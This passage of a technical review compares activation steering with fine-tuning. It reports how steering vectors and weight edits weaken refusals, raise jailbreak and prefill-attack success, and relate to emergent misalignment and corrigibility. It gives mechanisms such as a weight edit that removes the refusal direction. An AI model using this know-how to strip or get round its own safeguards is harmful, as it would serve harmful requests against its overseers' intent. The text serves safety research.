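Goyal and Daumé found some support for this account in the models' activations. When they plotted the activations along the two main directions of variation, harmful requests with a jailbreak attached landed close to harmless ones. The plot is only suggestive, because the two kinds of request could still be separated in the thousands of dimensions it leaves out.

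Fine-tuning that lowered every reading by 2 would have the same fault.

### When irrelevant text misleads the model

In their second experiment, Goyal and Daumé steered models to trust a supplied passage over their own memory. This is useful when a company wants a chatbot to answer from up-to-date documents. Steering should not stop the models from answering correctly from memory, so they tested this with no passage and with a passage on a similar topic that doesn't answer the question. For a question about who won a basketball championship in 1994, such a passage might name the 1996 winner.

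The results below are again for difference-of-means steering, as the percentage of answers that matched.

| Model | Follows the updated passage | Correct with no passage | Correct with a distracting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

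This is the clearest evidence here that side effects can grow on unfamiliar inputs. The models lost at most 5 points with no passage, but between 13 and 21 with a distracting one. The training examples showed when to rely on a passage and when to answer from memory, but never when to ignore a passage. The vector seems to have made the models rely on any text they were given. Fine-tuning on the same examples could easily have the same effect.

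### Vectors built for harmless purposes

Goyal and Daumé's vectors were related to refusal. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) also tested a vector with an unrelated purpose, which was to make a model write its answers in JSON, a structured format that software can read. A second vector, built from harmless instructions, made models more compliant. The researchers then gave each model 400 harmful requests.

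On Llama 2 7B Chat, the JSON vector raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 61% to 74%, but it also raised the share of plain harmful requests that succeeded from 0% to 11.5%. On Llama 3 8B, the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, while the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2% to 38.5%. The benefit was far too small to justify that increase, since the model had almost no needless refusals to fix.

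These vectors weakened plain refusals far more than Goyal and Daumé's did, most likely because Goyal and Daumé checked harmful requests when they chose the steering strength. In a preliminary test, Xiong and colleagues found that adding harmful prompts to the data used to build the vector reduced the damage.

Steering also helped an automated attack that keeps rewriting a request in response to the model's replies. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the attack succeeded 77% of the time without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Two other attacks also succeeded more often with steering, but each was tested on only 50 requests, so a rise from 10% to 20% means five more successes.

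Xiong and colleagues trace much of the problem to the first few words of an answer, where steering changed the output probabilities most. Refusals usually begin with an apology. If the JSON vector makes the model begin with an opening bracket instead, the model has already started to answer and tends to continue. An operator could apply the vector only when a user asks for JSON, but an attacker could then trigger it by asking for JSON.

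Steering can also make a model harder to attack. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues) built CAA vectors for nine behaviours in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the vector, the success rate of two simple attacks rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. Steering toward sycophancy generally made the attacks more successful. Steering toward coordination with other AIs, which sounds more worrying, made the models more resistant.

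The researchers attribute the effect to overlap between the vectors and the direction that controls refusal. For one of the attacks, the angle between each vector and this direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vector's effect on safety in five models, but almost none in the smallest model. This supports the entanglement account of side effects. Yet when the researchers removed the overlapping part from each vector, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%. Refusal may depend on several directions, or later layers may rebuild the removed part.

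A vector that makes attacks less successful can also make a model too cautious. Steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights, using a vector that was aligned with the refusal direction, lowered attack success but made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

The researchers used MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, to check whether the models had simply become less capable. They tested three of the vectors at their strongest settings in both directions.

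| Model | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, range when steered | Largest change on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 59.6% | 51.1–56.0% | 3.7 points |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0% | 22.0% | 1.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6% | 66.5–67.1% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1% | 42.9–58.4% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2% | 75.0–78.4% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7% | 81.1–81.4% | 0 |

Most changes were under 5 points, and the researchers conclude that steering preserved general ability, but the exceptions weaken that conclusion. Llama 2 lost up to 8.5 points on MMLU. Qwen 7B gained up to 12.3, which is unlikely to reflect new knowledge, and its unsteered score was 20 points below that of a smaller Qwen model, so the test probably failed to read many of its answers. Gemma scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so its scores could not show a loss. Each of the four Qwen models had the same TriviaQA score, to a tenth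 of a point, under every steering vector. Steering strong enough to change refusals would normally change at least a few factual answers too, so the steering may not have been active during that test.

### Safety after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also weaken safety by accident. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training an aligned model on ordinary, harmless datasets can make it more willing to answer harmful requests, and that a few examples chosen by an attacker can remove its safeguards. Xiong and colleagues describe a 2025 follow-up by Razin and colleagues on direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This training widens the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, but it can lower both. The lost probability goes to other answers, some of which may mean the opposite of the preferred one, so training a model to refuse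 unsafe requests can make it refuse them less often.

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the training data. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment in 2025, after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This did not happen when the training requests gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a security class. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code, as well as how to write it.

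Steering may not avoid this problem. Constant vectors matched LoRAs on most of the narrow tasks Wang and colleagues tried, so a vector trained on the same insecure code might change the model just as broadly. The JSON vector's effect on refusals is a mild example of a narrow change affecting other behavior.

Harmless fine-tuning doesn't always weaken refusals, however. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned five chat models on a general instruction dataset. The models refused 90% of harmful requests on average before training and 94% afterwards. About 0.1% of the training examples were refusals, which may have been enough to preserve the behavior, but Glass and colleagues didn't vary that share. They also tested only plain requests, so they would have missed the kind of damage that Goyal and Daumé found.

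### Training a model after steering it

The study used those five models as a baseline for its main question, whether steering survives later training. For example, a company might build a steering change into a model's weights and release the model, and customers might then fine-tune it on their own data.

A developer can build some kinds of steering into the weights exactly. If $d$ is a direction of length 1 that stands for a behaviour, the developer changes each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

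$$W' = W - a\,d\,d^\top W$$

With $a = 1$, the matrix's output has no component along $d$. A smaller $a$ weakens the behaviour instead of removing it, and changing the minus sign to a plus amplifies it.

Glass and colleagues made two such edits to five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, one that removed refusals and one that made answers shorter. They then trained all the weights further with either SFT or RLHF. Neither dataset was designed to undo the edits, but both pushed slightly against the removal of refusals. The table gives averages over the five models.

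| Behaviour | Original | After the edit | After further SFT | After further RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

SFT removed 69% of the edit's effect on refusals, while RLHF removed 2%. The two used different data, so this doesn't show that RLHF itself preserves edits better. The SFT examples included written refusals for the model to copy, whereas RLHF only gave low rewards to harmful answers. The edit had also shortened answers, and most of that effect remained because little in either dataset called for longer ones. These figures are averages, and individual models differed widely. SOLAR 10.7B, for example, returned to its original answer length and refusal rate after SFT.

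Further training reversed at most 0.79% of any edit to the weights, even in models that had gone back to refusing. Glass and colleagues conclude that another mechanism in the models produced the old behaviour, but they did not trace it. Checking that the edit is still there therefore doesn't confirm that a steered behaviour has survived, so a developer has to test the behaviour again.

Ordinary steering avoids part of this problem, because whoever runs the model can compute a new vector after each round of training. Glass and colleagues recommend this where possible. They did not first train models to refuse less or answer briefly and then train them further, so we can't tell from their study whether a steered behaviour lasts longer than a trained one.

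### Putting both methods through the same test

SteerScope and the study of logical reasoning by Maraia and colleagues both tested steering and fine-tuning on languages missing from the training data, and neither method did consistently better. There is less evidence about attacks. Sun and colleagues measured refusals of adversarial requests under both methods, but refusal was the effect both methods were meant to produce. None of the studies above compares how much safety a steered model and a fine-tuned model with the same target effect lose under attack.

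*Steering Awareness* (2025) comes closest to comparing steering and fine-tuning under adversarial pressure. The study used LoRA to train Qwen 2.5 32B to detect when it was being steered, then gave the original and trained models 100 harmful requests, with and without a steering vector built to make them comply.

| Steering strength | Original model complied | LoRA-trained model complied |
|---|---|---|
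| 0 | 1% | 23% |
| 4 | 2% | 34% |
| 8 | 4% | 37% |
| 16 | 13% | 49% |

A LoRA trained for an unrelated purpose weakened refusals more than a vector built to break them, even though its training data included ordinary chat examples meant to preserve normal behaviour. Combining the two weakened refusals by more than the sum of their separate effects. At a strength of 16, the vector raised compliance by 12 points in the original model and by 26 in the trained one. This fits the simple model of refusal above, in which training brings many requests closer to the threshold and steering pushes them over it.

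The evidence suggests that neither method protects safety by default, and that after either one a model can pass every test on plain requests and still have become easier to attack. It doesn't show that fine-tuning is generally less safe, because the steering vector may have been weak, and learning to notice steering is a very different training target from answering harmful requests.

Fine-tuning or conditional steering might learn to treat disguised requests differently from harmless ones, which a constant vector can't do. Both would need examples of attacks to learn from, and Goyal and Daumé warn that tuning on known jailbreaks may not help against new ones.

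Their experiment would be a good basis for comparing steering and fine-tuning directly. A researcher could train a LoRA on the same 256 examples, stop when the fine-tuned model answers as many harmless requests that sound alarming as the steered model does, and then run the same 2,500 attacks on both models.

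## Steering during training and training for steering

Developers can combine steering with fine-tuning. They can apply a steering vector while fine-tuning a model and then remove the vector, fine-tune a model so that later steering does less damage, or train a steering rule and a weight change together and keep both.

### Preventative steering

Anthropic's 2025 paper on persona vectors introduced preventative steering. A persona vector is a difference-of-means vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy, hallucination or "evil". In ordinary steering, an operator can subtract this vector from a finished model's activations. In preventative steering, the developer instead adds the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and stops adding it before anyone uses the model.

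Steering a model toward evil during training is meant to keep it from becoming evil. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual explanation, that with the vector added, the model doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data. Suppose the training answers fit best when the activation sits at 5 along the trait direction, and the model starts at 1. If the vector adds the missing 4, the model doesn't have to learn that shift itself.

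| Vector adds during training | Error before training | Shift built into the weights | Position after removing the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | +4 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| 10 | 6 | −6 | −5 |

A vector of 4 leaves the model nothing to learn along this direction. A vector of 10 overshoots so far that the model fits the data worse than it did without the vector, and training pushes the model in the opposite direction.

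*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this overshoot in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on malicious advice. At strength 2, the vector raised the model's initial loss on the advice from 3.70 to 3.97 and reversed the direction in which training pushed the activations along it. Ordinary training left the activations 5.7 units further toward evil than in the original model, while preventative steering left them 7.0 units further away from it. Stronger vectors also gave better protection even though they raised the loss, so having less to learn can't be the whole explanation. The evil score after training was 92 out of 100 with no vector, 63 at strength 1, 33 at strength 2 and 3 at strength 9.

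A single direction can't either. When Grant and colleagues used no vector and only deleted the part of the training signal along the evil direction, the model still scored 89.6, compared with 90.0 normally.

### The cost at an equal target effect

The best comparison with ordinary steering is in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), by Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi, who also co-wrote the persona vectors paper. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. This raised its accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. They then used each method to bring the hallucination score back to its original level of about 20 out of 100.

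| Method | Strength needed | Accuracy on new facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | – | 93% | – |
| Steering the finished model | 2.0 | 37% | Fell substantially |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% | Largely preserved |

With the target effect equal, steering the finished model lowered accuracy on the new facts by 56 points, while preventative steering lowered it by 14. The better model was fine-tuned and ran without a vector. A vector against hallucination may make a model less likely to state anything it has low confidence in, including facts it has just learned. This result comes from one model and one set of facts, so the gap could be smaller elsewhere.

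The original paper reported that preventative steering caused little or no loss in MMLU scores, but readers have disputed this. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader pointed to a condition in which steering at a strength of 1.0 cut the evil score from about 90 to about 50, but also cut MMLU from about 58% to about 50%. If those figures are right, eight points is a substantial loss for removing less than half of the trait.

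Another reader asked whether the method would do more harm on ordinary training data. One of the paper's authors replied with a preliminary test on correct medical advice, using the evil vector at strength 3. The original model scored 72.4% on MMLU, the model fine-tuned with steering 72.3%, and the model fine-tuned without it 68.8%. Training reduced medical mistakes from 12% to 4% in both cases, so the vector didn't stop the model learning, and it may have prevented the MMLU loss that ordinary fine-tuning caused. But correct medical advice doesn't make a model evil, so the vector had nothing to suppress. The result suggests that the method does little damage on harmless data, and it doesn't explain the fall from 58% to 50%.

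Chen and Arditi later ran a more useful test on harmless medical data. The model already showed some sycophancy and hallucination, and preventative steering reduced both to about zero with a negligible change in MMLU score.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, also found stable MMLU scores in three models. As they raised the steering strength from 0 to 3, scores never varied by more than 2.1 points for any combination of model and trait. But steering sometimes had little effect on the target trait. Llama 3.1 8B still showed hallucination at 94.6% when steered at full strength during training, so its steady MMLU score is weak evidence that effective steering preserves capabilities. The sycophancy result for the same model is better evidence, because the trait fell from at least 89% to 27.9%. Tang and colleagues steered one layer,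 while Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may explain why hallucination fell so much less in Tang's study.

### What the model fails to learn

MMLU mostly tests what a model knew before fine-tuning, but preventative steering can also interfere with what the model learns during fine-tuning. To measure this, Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious advice in capital letters. Ideally, the model would learn to write in capitals without becoming evil. Ordinary training produced 99.4% capitals and an evil score of 91.9. Preventative steering at strength 2 cut the evil score to 37.5 but also cut the capitals to 50.8%. Strengths of 3 and above blocked nearly all of both.

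Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in a wider comparison, *Inoculation Adapters*. They trained models in nine setups where the data taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as answering in French and giving dangerous advice. Methods that suppressed more of the unwanted trait generally kept less of the wanted one. They also replaced the steering vector with a LoRA trained on the unwanted trait, which they froze during the main training and then removed. When they let the model learn how strongly to apply this LoRA to each input, the method kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed more of the unwanted one. The uncertainty is wide, so the advantage may be small.

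Preventative steering can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the hallucination vector reduced Llama's compliance with harmful requests from 61.0% to 22.0%. Much of this reduction probably came from undoing harm caused by the training data, since the same model trained on sycophantic answers complied only 8.2% of the time without any vector. With the sycophancy vector, Qwen2.5-14B's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one safety test, but it did slightly better on another.

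Steering vectors can also help a model learn during fine-tuning. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between a model's activations on the reference answer to a problem and on its own answer, then shifted the activations toward the reference during fine-tuning. With the vector removed after training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.2% on GSM8K, compared with 76.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Random vectors lowered the score of a smaller Qwen model, so the direction mattered. Adding the vector back at inference time removed the gain. This method might also cause less forgetting, since training on answers closer to a model's own tends to, but the GSM8K scores don't test this because they only measure the skill the training was meant to improve.

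### Training a model to tolerate steering

In 2024, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, in *Steering Without Side Effects*, tried the reverse order, fine-tuning first and steering afterwards. They called the method KL-then-steer. At most training steps, they steered Llama 2 7B Chat with a randomly chosen vector $v$ at a random strength. They then trained a LoRA to bring the steered model's outputs on ordinary questions $x$ back to those of the original, unsteered model:

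$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,v}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta,v}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $p_{\theta,v}$ is the steered model with the LoRA and $p_0$ is the original. Stickland and colleagues found that steering still worked on jailbreaks, though one might expect this training to cancel its effect everywhere. Jailbreaks look very different from the ordinary questions used in training.

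The next table compares this model with the original and with a LoRA trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO). In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and the model continues it. MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10 for helpfulness. Negative steering strengths push the model toward refusing harmful requests.

| Model | Strength | Jailbreaks that succeed | Prefill attacks that succeed | MT-Bench |
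|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | −0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | −0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| DPO LoRA | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| Both LoRAs | −0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |

At a steering strength of −0.75, the original and the trained model resisted both kinds of attack equally well. Steering had lowered the original model's MT-Bench score by 1.86 points, and training recovered 0.50 of them, or about a quarter. The benefit was much larger for jailbreaks alone. The trained model lost only 0.10 points in cutting the jailbreak success rate to 17.7%, while the original had to lose 1.86 points to reach a similar rate.

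The plain DPO LoRA did better still, with the same MT-Bench score as KL-then-steer at −0.5 and a lower success rate for both kinds of attack. So fine-tuning had the larger target effect at equal measured capability. The comparison may slightly favour the LoRA, because the preferred answers in half of its training data were written by GPT-4, which also judged MT-Bench. Stickland and colleagues conclude that steering is useful on top of LoRA rather than as a replacement for it. They report in their abstract that the best combination prevents 44% of jailbreaks, but the largest reduction for KL-then-steer in their main results is only a third, from 20.3% to 13.5%.

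An operator can get a similar benefit without retraining. Steering the original model only on prompts that a separate safety classifier flagged did about as well as KL-then-steer in Stickland and colleagues' tests. The classifier flagged none of the MT-Bench questions, but running it roughly doubled the memory needed. An advantage of KL-then-steer is that one round of training can cover several steering vectors. The same trained model was also more accurate than the original when they steered both against sycophancy.

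Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) later pursued a similar aim in *STR* by retraining only the part of the model that receives the steering. They replaced one feed-forward block with a wider network in which few units are active at a time. They trained it so that steering had its intended effect, answers to harmful requests stayed the same under steering, and all outputs stayed the same without steering. They then froze the new block and built an ordinary steering vector for it. The next table shows their results for CAA toward corrigibility, with harmful requests from three datasets not used in training.

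| Model | Corrigibility: unsteered | Corrigibility: CAA | Corrigibility: CAA with new block | Harmful requests that succeed: unsteered | Harmful requests that succeed: CAA | Harmful requests that succeed: CAA with new block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.1% | 80.3% | 79.5% | 11.4% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 17.2% | 25.8% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 73.2% | 81.5% | 84.1% | 10.9% | 32.8% | 12.3% |

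On the smallest model, plain CAA raised corrigibility by only three points and quadrupled the success rate of harmful requests. The new block removed nearly all of that increase in harmful responses, with almost the same effect on corrigibility. But some of the effect on corrigibility came from the training itself. With the new block and no steering, Gemma-3-12B's corrigibility score rose to 78.2%, which was nearly half of the total gain.

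Yu and colleagues tested safety but not knowledge or reasoning. Their results show that a developer can protect a behaviour by training for it, but not what happens to abilities left out of that training. Both methods also change the model's computation before steering begins, so a developer who uses either can no longer claim that the model runs on its original weights alone.

### Training weights and activations together

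Adila and colleagues trained a steering rule and a LoRA at the same time, because each can produce changes that the other can't. In their simplified model of a transformer block, the output becomes

$$(I + PQ)\big(x + (W_2 + BA)F(x)\big)$$

where $PQ$ is the steering rule and $BA$ is the LoRA. Early in training both are small, so their product is negligible and the output changes by about

$$PQ\,\big(x + W_2F(x)\big) + BA\,F(x)$$

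Gradient descent trains the steering rule and the LoRA on the same errors. If the output is too low along some direction, both can learn to push along it, so the second adds little to the first. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this overlap, but Adila and colleagues observed it in a Llama model, where the 50 strongest directions of the two updates matched closely.

To prevent it, they remove from the steering rule any output direction that the LoRA already uses:

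$$P \leftarrow (I - VV^\top)P$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the LoRA's possible outputs. If the LoRA pushes along $(1, 0)$ and the steering rule would push along $(0.8, 0.6)$, the constraint reduces the rule's push to $(0, 0.6)$.

They report that joint training beats either method alone by up to 3.8%. This figure appears to come from BoolQ on Llama 3.2 1B, where constrained joint training scored 88.5% and a rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7%. But a rank-16 LoRA, with slightly more trained parameters than the joint method, scored 88.4%, and so did joint training without the constraint. Across nine combinations of model and task, constrained joint training was best on three, by at most 0.6 points, tied for best on two, and lost on four. The constraint helped more reliably, improving on unconstrained joint training in seven of the nine.

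Adila and colleagues report no test of side effects for joint training either, so we don't know whether it causes more or less forgetting than a LoRA alone. The finished model depends on both a weight change and a steering rule, and either could reduce its capabilities. Switching off only the steering rule would leave a LoRA trained to work with it, so restoring the original model requires removing both.
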